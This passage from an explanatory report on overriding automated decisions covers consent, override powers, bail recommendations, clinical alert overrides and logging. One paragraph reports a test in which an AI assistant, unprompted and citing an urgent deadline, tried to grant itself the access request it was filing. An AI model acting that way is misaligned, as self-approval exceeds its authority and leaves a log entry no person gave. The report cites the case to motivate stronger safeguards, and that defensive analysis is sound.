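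The software doesn't need to understand what a taxpayer writes in the field, because any entry can send the return to an official. The entry also gives the official a reason to look at a particular point, whereas the Dutch civil servants received only an unexplained risk score. But the field works best for people who know it exists and can describe what is unusual about their case. A taxpayer who doesn't realise that software may misread her return has no reason to write anything.

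The grant agency could ask, "Is there anything about your claim that an official should read?" and send every claim with an answer to the review tier. It should also let claimants request an official without giving a reason, because some who want one can't explain why.

### Stretched purposes, lost withdrawals and self-approval

Even a good consent record doesn't prevent misuse if the software checks only whether someone consented, and not what they consented to. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government charges that it had used phone numbers and email addresses for targeted advertising after telling people it was collecting them to secure their accounts. A grant agency would make a similar mistake if it treated a claimant's consent to an automated decision as permission to train a fraud model on her payslips. To prevent this, its software has to compare the intended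 use with the recorded purpose before each use of the data.

Software agents can exceed their authorization in much the same way. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid access token, which lets it into a system, without delegated authority for a particular request. An automatic check that reads the conversation can also mistake approval of one action for approval of the next.

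Refusals and withdrawals of consent can get lost when several systems hold copies of them. In July 2018 the UK government disclosed that a supplier's coding error had kept the objections of about 150,000 patients in England from reaching NHS Digital, the body that distributed patient data. The patients had asked their doctors not to share their confidential records for purposes other than their own care, but NHS Digital had continued to release the records for research and planning. The patients had no way to see that NHS Digital had never received their objections.

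Even a delay of a few hours can cause a system to act on consent that has been withdrawn. Suppose the agency's decision software copies all consent flags at midnight. A claimant withdraws consent at 9 a.m., and the software uses the old flag to decide her claim at 3 p.m. Under Article 7, her withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but this decision came six hours after she withdrew. The agency should read the original record at the moment of decision, or at least set a maximum age for copies. It can test the whole chain by withdrawing consent for a dummy claimant and checking which systems still show consent.

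The third failure is an agent that can approve its own request. Vuppala's column describes a test of an assistant that his team had built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access directly, though nobody had told it to. If such an agent can also approve requests, the log will contain an approval that no person gave, like the boxes that Orange Romania's sales staff ticked.

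For risky actions, Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a security key or a face scan that checks for a live person. A service separate from the agent should carry out the action, using the approved details from the stored record, not from what the agent reports. Vuppala would test this by giving the agent a properly signed-in user and an urgent deadline, then letting it try to grant access without an approval. The application should refuse and leave the user's permissions unchanged.

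## Who may override, and how far

Nobody can stop an official who can override the grant agency's model, send the money and edit the log, just as nobody can stop an AI agent that can approve its own requests. The agency therefore has to limit who may override the model, whether they may make the outcome more lenient or more severe, and whether they may change one claim, a class of claims or the whole system. Without these limits, an official with "override rights" can refuse claims as well as pay them, and can do so for one claim or a thousand.

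### The people who could hold the power

The frontline reviewer has the best case for deciding individual claims, because she has read the file. If the model recommends a refusal because a claimant's income jumped in March, the reviewer can see that the jump was a redundancy payment. Reviewers typically abuse the power to override by applying a private rule. A reviewer who distrusts self-employed people can refuse them one at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable by itself.

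A supervisor sees the work of several reviewers, so she can notice that one of them refuses twice as often as the rest. She is also a sensible choice to decide large or unusual claims. But she answers for the budget, and she may press reviewers to meet a target, or change a decision herself without opening the file.

Operators, the staff who run the software day to day, know little about any claimant, but they may be the first to notice a fault, such as the model starting to read every payslip from one employer as blank. They need the power to stop the system but not the power to decide claims. When they abuse their position, they typically do so by quietly moving the risk threshold to clear a backlog. This can change how hundreds of claims are treated without adding an override to the log.

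The affected person can't hold the override power herself, since most claimants would approve their own grants. But she can require someone else to consider an override, and she may be the only person who knows that the agency has a fact wrong. Some claimants will keep asking until they find a generous reviewer, so the agency can allow one fresh review on the same evidence and another if the claimant has new evidence. The agency can abuse this arrangement too, by hiding the request form or sending the claim back to the official who refused it.

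### Leniency, severity and blame

American judges set bail, the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models a judge who worries about her reputation. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but if she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can show that she was wrong. She therefore has a reason to be severe even when the evidence favours release.

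The grant agency's reviewers are in a similar position. An auditor can find a grant that went to an ineligible person, but someone who is wrongly refused may just give up. The agency can counter this by requiring reviewers to write down a reason specific to the claim when they refuse one that the model recommended approving.

Overrides towards leniency are more open to corruption, because a reviewer can share the proceeds of a false payment. Over nearly two decades, a manager in the District of Columbia's tax office stole more than $48 million through false property-tax refunds. Other officials had to approve the refunds but did so without much scrutiny. The agency therefore needs a second person who actually checks payments, at least those above a certain amount.

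### One claim, a class or the whole system

A reviewer who finds a misread payslip can correct that one claim. If the same fault affects 300 claims with payslips from one employer, correcting them separately is slow, and some reviewers will miss the fault. A class override covers all of them at once, for example by sending every claim with that employer's payslips to the review tier.

A class override is risky because it can change policy without anyone having to defend the change in a single case. Albright cites a 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose software recommended whether to detain or release people. Release rates fell by half after the agency removed the release recommendation, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects. Even so, such a change needs approval from someone with the authority to change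 the policy openly.

Halting the whole system should be easier than restarting it. A reviewer who sees the model paying the same claimant every hour shouldn't have to find a director first. But the agency makes about 400 automatic payments each working day, so a two-day halt delays about 800 grants. One reasonable arrangement would let any reviewer or operator stop automatic payments at once, require a supervisor to confirm or lift the halt the same day, and require two people to agree to a restart.

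### Separation of duties and second signatures

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no one person can both act improperly and hide it. In the grant agency, one official would propose an override payment, another would approve it, the finance system would send the money, and someone outside the team would check the log. Each of them could still make a mistake, but stealing a grant would normally take at least two people.

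A second signature is worth much less if the second person relies on the first. Suppose two officials review payments and each catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. If they check independently, the first catches 60 of every 100 wrong payments and the second catches 24 of the remaining 40, for a total of 84. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the total stays at 60. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires each person to verify the match separately. The agency could have the second official decide before seeing the first official's decision.

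Officials can also avoid the second signature by splitting the payment. If the limit is £500, a £900 grant can become two payments of £450. Applying the limit to each claimant's monthly total would prevent this, as the cumulative limit does for small online payments. The agency should also rotate the pairs of signatories, because two people who always sign for each other may stop checking.

### Emergency access

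A family facing eviction tonight can't wait for a second signature. When an official uses emergency access to skip that signature, the system should alert a colleague at once.

The agency can limit the damage by allowing only what the emergency requires. A duty officer might be allowed to pay £300 towards the rent tonight and leave the rest of the claim for the morning. The next day, a colleague asks whether the officer had good reason to think the case was urgent and whether £300 was sensible. If she judges the officer by how the case turned out, officers will avoid using emergency access even when a family needs it.

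If nobody reviews the uses of emergency access, it becomes an ordinary way to avoid the check. The agency could suspend an officer's emergency access if her past uses remain unreviewed after a week, though it would need another officer on duty to take over.

### Hospital dispensing cabinets

Hospitals have long experience with this kind of shortcut. On many wards, nurses take drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised store that restricts and tracks access. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 publications on these cabinets. Usually, a pharmacist checks the doctor's order before the nurse can take the drug. The override lets the nurse take it before this check, because a patient having a seizure at 3 a.m. may come to more harm from waiting than from an unchecked order.

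Aschenbrenner, in a 2023 article summarised by Jung and colleagues, warns that frequent overrides outside emergencies contribute to medication errors. If a pharmacist takes forty minutes to check a routine order and the patient is in pain, an override gets the patient the drug sooner, and nearly always nothing goes wrong. After a few months, the nurse may think of the override as the normal way to open the drawer.

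In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee went to get the sedative Versed for a patient who was anxious about a scan. She typed "VE" into the drug cabinet, but it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, searched again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide. Her defence argued that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get round delays while it changed its records software.

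The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommends that hospitals allow overrides only for drugs that patients may need urgently, and that they require nurses to type at least five letters of the drug's name. Five letters would have distinguished Versed from vecuronium. Aschenbrenner wants nurses to join the committees that oversee the cabinets, which makes sense because they know why they override. Faster pharmacist checks probably deserve more attention than these measures, since they remove the reason for overriding. If a hospital only shortens the override list, nurses under pressure may resort to other workarounds, such as borrowing a dose meant for another patient.

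Nobody can take a drug back once the patient has received it, so reviewing an override later mainly helps future patients. If 40 of a ward's 50 overrides in a month are for the same anti-nausea drug late at night, the hospital may need a night pharmacist, or it could decide that this drug doesn't need the prior check.

### Kentucky makes release the default

Kentucky has tried both a default that judges could override and a programme that bypassed them. House Bill 463, in force from June 2011, made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A pretrial officer, who was a court employee, scored each defendant from 0 to 24, mostly on criminal history. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes.

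The legislature was asking for a large change, since about 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32 per cent of all cases. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The Intercept (2020) reports that judges who ignored the scores faced no oversight or penalty.

The law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of defendants released before trial, with or without paying bail, rose by only 4 points, and would have risen by 37 if every judge had followed the recommendations. The median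 judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and found a larger effect. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 points in the first group, from 31 to about 46 per cent. Her result is compatible with Stevenson's, because judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of the cases and her data end before most of the later decline.

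Albright then tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, and officers calculated it the same way, so any change should come mainly from the recommendation. Near the cut-off of 14, where defendants on either side have nearly the same score, release without money bail rose by 6.2 percentage points more for those who got the recommendation. The release rate for defendants who scored exactly 14 was 16 per cent. Some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law required it, and Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80 per cent of cases before then. After adjusting for this, she attributes a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation.

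Her explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say the legislature advised the release. The effect also appears among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, for whom a low score would have given judges little information. But the law also required judges to give a reason for an override. Some may have followed the recommendation to avoid that trouble, or because they took it as a statement of what the public wanted. The data fit all of these explanations.

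### Overrides by race and county

In her later work, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. In her 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, she found this gap mainly among moderate-risk defendants. She also found that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents moved further towards the new default. The law could therefore widen the racial gap across the state even if each judge treated all defendants alike.

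The gap shows that a uniform recommendation won't produce uniform treatment if each judge can override it for almost any reason. It doesn't prove discrimination in any one case, because two people with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a judge, who also hears about the alleged incident.

An advisory committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) concluded that the risk tool had failed to reduce detention, and that similar defendants faced widely different release conditions across the state. The committee cited a 2016 study by the Pegasus Institute, which found that more than 64,000 people accused of nonviolent, nonsexual offences spent an average of 109 days in jail because they couldn't afford bail. About 70 per cent of them were low to moderate risk. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* likewise found large differences between counties,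 with money bail in nearly 60 per cent of cases statewide.

### Release without a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in its Administrative Release programme, which let pretrial officers release certain defendants without calling a judge. These defendants owed no money, even if they later missed court. According to *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025), the arrest had to be an ordinary one (not, for example, on a warrant for missing court), and every charge had to be on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. The defendant also needed a score below 8 on a newer scale from 2 to 12. About 21 per cent of all cases qualified.

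In 99 of the state's 120 counties, Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the programme began there. The method assumes that, without the programme, the two groups would have continued to follow the same trend. She found no sign that police or pretrial officers manipulated who counted as eligible.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before | Change |
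|---|---|---|
| Released with no financial conditions | 19.8% | Up 50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | Down 20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76% | Up 13.7 points |
| Hours in jail before trial | – | Down about 42% |
| Missed a court date | – | Up 3.3 points |
| Rearrested before trial | – | Up 0.7 points, not statistically significant |

The programme's 50-point rise is more than three times the figure for the 2011 law, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the rise came from people who would otherwise have had unsecured bail, which costs nothing unless they break the conditions. Money bail is the fairer comparison. The 2011 law cut it from 69 to about 54 per cent of low- and moderate-risk cases, or by roughly a fifth. The automatic programme cut it by almost two-thirds, though in a group with much less serious charges. The programme's effect also grew over the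 first few quarters as counties learned to run it, whereas judges gradually followed the 2011 default less often.

The eligible group spent a total of 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. Missed dates and rearrests rose more among the people who would otherwise have had to pay for release. Of those who would have turned up in court, 12 per cent now missed a date, and of those who would have stayed out of trouble, 4.6 per cent were rearrested. But 47 per cent got out within a day who otherwise wouldn't have, so about ten people were spared a longer stay in jail for each new rearrest. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the new offences were and how much weight one gives to a night in jail.

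The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* summarises research on more than a million people booked into Kentucky jails between 2009 and 2018, which found that detention didn't improve court attendance or reduce rearrests. This doesn't directly contradict Albright, because someone who has posted bail stands to lose money if he misses court, however long he spent in jail. Both findings suggest that judges improved safety rather little when they overrode the default to demand money from low-level defendants.

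When Kentucky took these cases from individual judges, discretion moved to the state's Supreme Court, which decided which charges and scores qualified. This is a class override. A later order extended automatic release to some of the lowest-level felonies. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, the court then narrowed automatic release several times, for instance by excluding people arrested again after an earlier automatic release. The state legislature may also intervene through a 2026 bill that, as introduced, would rewrite the rules for the risk tool.

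Illinois went further in 2023 and ended money bail, so its judges can't override the rule by demanding cash. They can still order detention. Albright cites a study that found daily jail populations fell by 16 to 18 per cent, less than expected.

### Who may pay, refuse, reopen or halt

Kentucky's experience suggests that if the grant agency wants reviewers to depart from a default only rarely, it has to require more of them than saying two words on the phone. For claims where it wants no departures, it needs a rule that bypasses the reviewer and a named person who can change that rule. The table shows one possible arrangement, with invented amounts.

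| Action | Claimant | Reviewer | Supervisor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay against the recommendation | May ask | Alone up to £500 a month per claimant | Second signature above £500 | No |
| Refuse or reduce against the recommendation | May appeal | Yes, with a reason specific to the claim | Assigns the appeal to a new reviewer | No |
| Pay in an emergency | May ask | Duty officer, up to £300 | Reviews it the next working day | No |
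| Reopen a decided claim | Once on the same evidence, again with new evidence | Decides, if she didn't decide it before | May order it if she finds an error | May report a fault |
| Halt one payment | May report a mistake | Yes, for one working day | May extend it, with a reason | No |
| Halt a class or all automatic payments | May report a fault | Yes, until a supervisor decides that day | Yes | Yes, until a supervisor decides that day |
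| Restart after a halt | No | No | Only with the operator | Only with the supervisor |
| Change the threshold or the eligible class | No | May propose | May propose | Carries it out after the agency's head approves |

Reviewers may halt all automatic payments but may not restart them, because a mistaken halt delays grants for a few hours, while a mistaken restart can send out hundreds of wrong ones. The supervisor is the weak point because she appears in nearly every row. If she is also the duty officer one night, someone else must review her emergency payments. An office with only three officials will sometimes have no suitable reviewer and will need to borrow one from another office.

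## Logging overrides and reading the log

The grant agency can limit who may override its model, but an authorized official can still be wrong. To find out how often that happens, the agency needs to record each decision in the review tier and later gather some evidence of whether the decision was correct.

### What an override record contains

When the reviewer pays the claimant whose redundancy payment the model treated as ordinary income, her record might look like this.

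| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20417 |
| System version | Model 3.2, with the risk threshold in force that day |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Evidence shown | Four payslips and the risk score; copy stored |
| Decision | Pay £400 |
| Person and role | Official 118, reviewer |
| Reason code | Fact wrong or misread |
| Free text | March payslip includes redundancy pay |
| Time taken | Opened 10:04, decided 10:11 |
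| Later outcome | Audit in June found the payment correct |

The version field includes the threshold because an operator can change the threshold without changing the model. The agency stores a copy of the evidence so that an auditor can judge the reviewer on what she could see at 10:11, even if a bank statement arrived a week later. Time taken is most informative when it is very short. A reviewer can't read four payslips in four seconds, but seven minutes could include a phone call about another claim.

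The last field is empty at first. An audit or appeal may fill it many months later, so the EU AI Act's general six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short.

Some hospitals keep a much less detailed record. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health data standards organisation HL7, lets a hospital's software report how a doctor responded to automated advice. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* allows only two outcomes, accepted and overridden. An override report may include a reason code, a comment, both or neither. If the doctor ignores the advice, the software sends no report, partly because she may still act on it later.

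The grant agency should record agreement in as much detail as disagreement. If the log contains only overrides, it has no trace of the mistake when a reviewer accepts a wrong refusal. And if only overrides require a reason, a reviewer with ninety claims left can save a minute by clicking "accept". The agency could reduce this incentive to agree by asking for a one-sentence reason on a random sample of agreements.

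### Writing a short list of reason codes

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected data on about three million alerts from ten American hospital sites in 2016. Users overrode 91 per cent of them. Each site offered between 3 and 100 override reasons. Of the 177 reasons in all, half had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used one list for every kind of alert, so a doctor could override a drug interaction warning with the reason "Patient is NOT pregnant".

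Three categories covered 78 per cent of the overrides with a reason: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. At the site that listed 100 reasons, users gave an optional reason for only 12 per cent of overrides. But a short list doesn't guarantee more answers. Two sites each offered three optional reasons, and users gave a reason for 82 per cent of overrides at one and 8 per cent at the other.

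The grant agency could start with six codes:

- a fact in the file is wrong, or the system misread it;
- the reviewer has evidence that the system didn't have;
- the facts are right, but the rule doesn't suit this case;
- the reviewer weighs the same evidence differently;
- the claim can't wait;
- other, with an explanation.

Each code should lead to a different response. For example, a misread payslip goes to the operators, while a rule that doesn't suit the case goes to whoever can change the rule. If two codes would lead to the same response, the agency can merge them. Before it introduces the list, it can ask two reviewers to code the same thirty old overrides and compare their answers. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users just pick the top item. To test this, the agency can change the order of the codes for a week. If the new top code becomes the most popular, they are probably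 right.

Some override codes record a promise to do something later. "Will monitor" and similar reasons made up 40 per cent of the explained overrides, but at nearly every site the doctor had to order the monitoring separately and could forget. "Defer to pharmacist" was even riskier, because the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. If a grant reviewer writes that she will phone the employer, the system should create a task with a due date.

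When reviewers choose "other" more often, somebody has to read their explanations. Suppose "other" rises from 10 to 60 of 200 monthly overrides. If forty of the explanations mention payslips from the same employer, the agency should repair the fault, since a new code would only count the affected cases. If they mention claimants who care for a sick relative, a situation nobody foresaw, the agency probably does need a new code or a new rule. If most are blank or contain only "x", the reviewers may have concluded that nobody reads them. Making the field compulsory won't solve this by itself, because people who have to type something often enter a space or random characters.

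### An alert that doctors overrode and still followed

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure at fifteen primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended a drug and preselected the order for it. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it and choose a reason.

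The alert fired 1,243 times in the year from February 2021. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6 per cent) and deferred it 182 times (14.6 per cent).

| Reason for the override | Number | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |

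The top three reasons account for 88 per cent of the overrides, and none of them is a rejection of the advice. For example, a doctor who wants to repeat the measurement may prescribe the drug ten minutes later. The free-text comments help to explain the delays. One doctor wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this type of alert). None of the codes covered this complaint about timing.

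Acceptances were also hard to interpret. After accepting an alert, a doctor still had to sign the orders. Doctors ordered the recommended blood test in 28.2 per cent of alerts but signed only 32.5 per cent of those orders, so about 9 per cent of alerts led to a signed test order from within the alert. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient discovered the error when losartan, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken, appeared on a visit summary.

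Yet the alert worked. Doctors who saw it signed orders in line with its advice in 49.9 per cent of cases, against 34.6 per cent for doctors who didn't, and the difference in blood pressure was statistically significant. Many doctors apparently read the advice, dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment in the usual way. The researchers could see this only because they also looked for matching orders outside the alert.

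### Where "49 to 96 per cent" comes from

Articles about medical alerts often say that doctors override 49 to 96 per cent of them. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Its table of override rates draws on nine studies published between 2000 and 2004.

The 96 per cent figure is the override rate for medium-severity alerts in a 2003 study. The 49 per cent figure comes from a 2000 study of allergy alerts, in which the rate rose to 73 per cent over five years. The table also has lower figures, such as 27 per cent for serious overdose warnings. The review mentions that figure as an exception, but later articles tend to omit it.

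*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) repeats the range without its date. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) credits it to a different research team and applies it only to drug-interaction alerts. A reader of either paper could easily mistake a summary of software from more than twenty years ago for a current measurement.

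*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors and other prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. The paper also cites a recent review that found override rates for allergy alerts of 44 to 97 per cent.

Even for a single kind of alert, an average can hide large differences between groups of patients. Massmann and colleagues studied warnings that a patient's genes could make certain painkillers riskier. Doctors followed 96.1 per cent of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for these drugs, but 25.1 per cent for patients who had received one within the previous 409 days.

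### Whether the overrides were right

Researchers often blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*, in which a doctor sees so many alerts that she starts to ignore even the important ones. The Alabama figures fit this explanation, but they also suggest that many of the alerts could reasonably be ignored. Only 9.7 per cent concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the drug before.

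The prescribers overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as the others (98.5 against 98.9 per cent). Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect the alert and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which seems meant for a different kind of alert.

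Somebody has to read the patient's record to judge whether an override was right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care between 2009 and 2011 that found 68.2 per cent appropriate. The most common danger among the rest was a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

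Other reviewers have judged overrides more favourably. In the 2003 study behind the 96 per cent figure, reviewers agreed with 95.6 per cent of the decisions to override a valid alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers initially accepted 11.8 per cent of alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of cases. Some alerts fired because a doctor had prescribed two anti-clotting drugs within fourteen days, even though the patient wasn't meant to take both at once.

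These results are hard to compare because the alerts, patients and judges were different. But they show that an override rate near 90 per cent can come from careful doctors responding to badly targeted alerts. A chart review is needed to find out whether that is the case in a particular hospital.

### Finding broken rules in the comments

Complaints can be more useful than codes for finding faults. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, examined 120 alert rules that had each drawn at least ten override comments at a large American health system. They read a sample of comments for each rule and checked them against the rule's logic and the patients' records. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that needed improvement, together 27 per cent of all the rules that fired during the study.

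One rule was supposed to warn doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent test. It also fired when the result field contained a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. Doctors complained that the patient's potassium was fine. After a repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because the database listed their drug under a slightly different class.

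Counting comments was a poor way to find these faults. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often an alert drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random selection. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and ranking them with a trained text classifier put 17 there. The health system decided that neither ranking was essential, since its staff could read all the comments every day. It now emails the comments to the team responsible and highlights the angry ones.

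A sudden change in the override rate can also reveal a problem. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, caused nearly half of all overrides. Three of the 11 had risen sharply, including one that warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. That alert surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic, but interviews linked the surge to the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around the same time, a connection the log alone couldn't have revealed.

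Neither method works for an alert that fails to appear, because nobody can override it or complain about it. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found this kind of failure particularly hard to detect. The grant agency has the same difficulty with claims that the model wrongly puts in the automatic tier, so it can't rely on the override log to find them.

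### Overriding a credit score

Banks distinguish overrides by direction. If a lender's cut-off is 620, approving an applicant who scores 600 is a *low-side override*, and refusing one who scores 650 is a *high-side override*. A loan officer might approve the first applicant because she has savings that the score does not include, and refuse the second because his employer has just closed.

US law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. In their joint 2009 fair-lending examination procedures, federal bank regulators list several warning signs that involve overrides: unclear guidance on when officers may override, files that don't document the reasons, and a relatively high percentage of overrides. Examiners also compare how a bank treated similar applicants from different groups.

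Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants score just below the cut-off, and officers approve 30 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants, always citing savings. Each approval may be sensible, and the difference alone doesn't prove discrimination. An examiner would look for Black applicants with similar savings whom the officers refused, and would check whether officers had asked everyone about savings. To find those refusals, she needs the files in which the officer followed the score, which is another reason to record agreement. Kentucky judges produced a similar disparity when they overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants.

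The reason code also matters to the applicant, because US lenders must give the main specific reasons for a refusal. If the officer refused an applicant because the applicant's employer had closed, the bank can't send a letter that lists only factors from the applicant's credit score.

When loan officers approve applicants who scored below the cut-off (low-side overrides), the bank eventually gets evidence about the officers' judgement. If these borrowers repay as often as people who scored just above the cut-off, the officers are probably noticing something useful. When officers refuse applicants who scored above the cut-off (high-side overrides), the bank gets no such evidence, because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

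### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two of the grant agency's reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 40 | 3 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 10 | 47 |
| Errors left | 20 | 94 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 6% |

With no reviewer, 50 errors would take effect. A misses 10 and adds 10, which leaves 20. B misses 47 and adds 47, which leaves 94, so the agency would have fewer errors without B. Both reviewers override 5 per cent of decisions, which is also the model's error rate, so a manager who knew both rates might think A and B perform equally well.

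The quickest way to tell reviewers A and B apart is to check their overrides. If a second official decides 25 of each reviewer's overridden claims without seeing the original decisions, she should disagree with about 5 of A's overrides and 23 or 24 of B's. To estimate each reviewer's catch rate, the agency must also check claims where the reviewer agreed with the system. In a random sample of 100 such claims from each reviewer, it would expect to find about one error for A and five for B. These are too few for a reliable estimate, so the agency needs a larger sample or test claims with known answers added to the queue.

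A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If A's rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent after an update, the model may have improved, or A may have stopped reading the files. Setting a target for the rate would make it less informative, since B could meet any target by overriding claims at random.

### Retraining a model on unchecked overrides

The agency may want to improve its model by training it on each reviewer's final decisions as if they were all correct. A's 1,000 decisions would include 20 wrong answers, and B's would include 94. A model that copied B perfectly would make 94 errors where the old one made 50. Because B would never override it, the override rate would fall from 5 per cent to zero, and the agency might conclude that the retraining had worked.

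Using only the overrides as corrections is even worse in B's case, because only three of B's corrections are right, compared with 40 of A's 50.

A model won't copy every mistake. Random errors partly cancel out in a large set of examples, but a consistent bias can survive, as critics of Canada's visa system warn. If B refuses self-employed people whom the old model would have paid, the new model may apply B's rule to all 10,000 claims a month. Other reviewers would receive these refusals as the system's recommendations, which automation bias would make harder to reject.

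Some related evidence comes from hospitals, where people rather than a learning system considered which alerts to remove. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that switching off drug-interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew and departments differed in how they monitored patients. An alert that a specialist can safely ignore may give a junior doctor on another ward new information. Some of the reasons for removing alerts were also questionable on safety grounds.

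Masud and colleagues suggest that a record of the patient having already received the drug is better evidence than the override itself. They estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52 to 70 per cent of its allergy alerts on this basis. But this presumes that the patient tolerated the drug, which a record of the dose doesn't establish. They recommend more research into how to suppress alerts without compromising safety.

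Banks also have a problem with missing outcomes, because they can't observe whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. If a bank labels everyone its officers refused as a bad risk, the model learns the officers' opinions. If it leaves those people out, the model learns only from approved applicants.

The agency should therefore record the reviewer's decision and the later outcome in separate fields, and train only on cases where an audit or other evidence has established the right answer. Those cases should include agreements as well as overrides. It should compare the new version with the old one on checked claims that were left out of the new model's training data. A second official checking twenty claims a day could get through all 50 of B's overrides in two and a half days and, if she judged them correctly, keep 47 wrong answers out of the training data.

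## Getting a real decision from the reviewer

An audit of reviewer B's overrides would show the grant agency that B hardly ever stops a mistake, but not why. B may be careless, but the job may also give the reviewer no chance to decide anything. In that case, a more careful replacement would do no better.

### Why a signature may decide nothing

A review is *nominal* when a person signs the decision but has no real effect on it. Suppose the model has mistaken a redundancy payment for salary and recommends a refusal. A reviewer could let the mistake through for any of these reasons:

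- **Time.** She has ninety seconds, and the payslips run to six pages.
- **Information.** Her screen shows the score and the claimant's total income, but not the payslips.
- **Authority.** She can record that she disagrees, but only her supervisor can change the result.
- **A penalty for disagreeing.** Agreement takes one click, while disagreement takes a form and a conversation with a manager who wants the queue cleared.
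- **Automation bias.** She has the file, the time and the authority, but the model has been right all week and she doesn't look closely.

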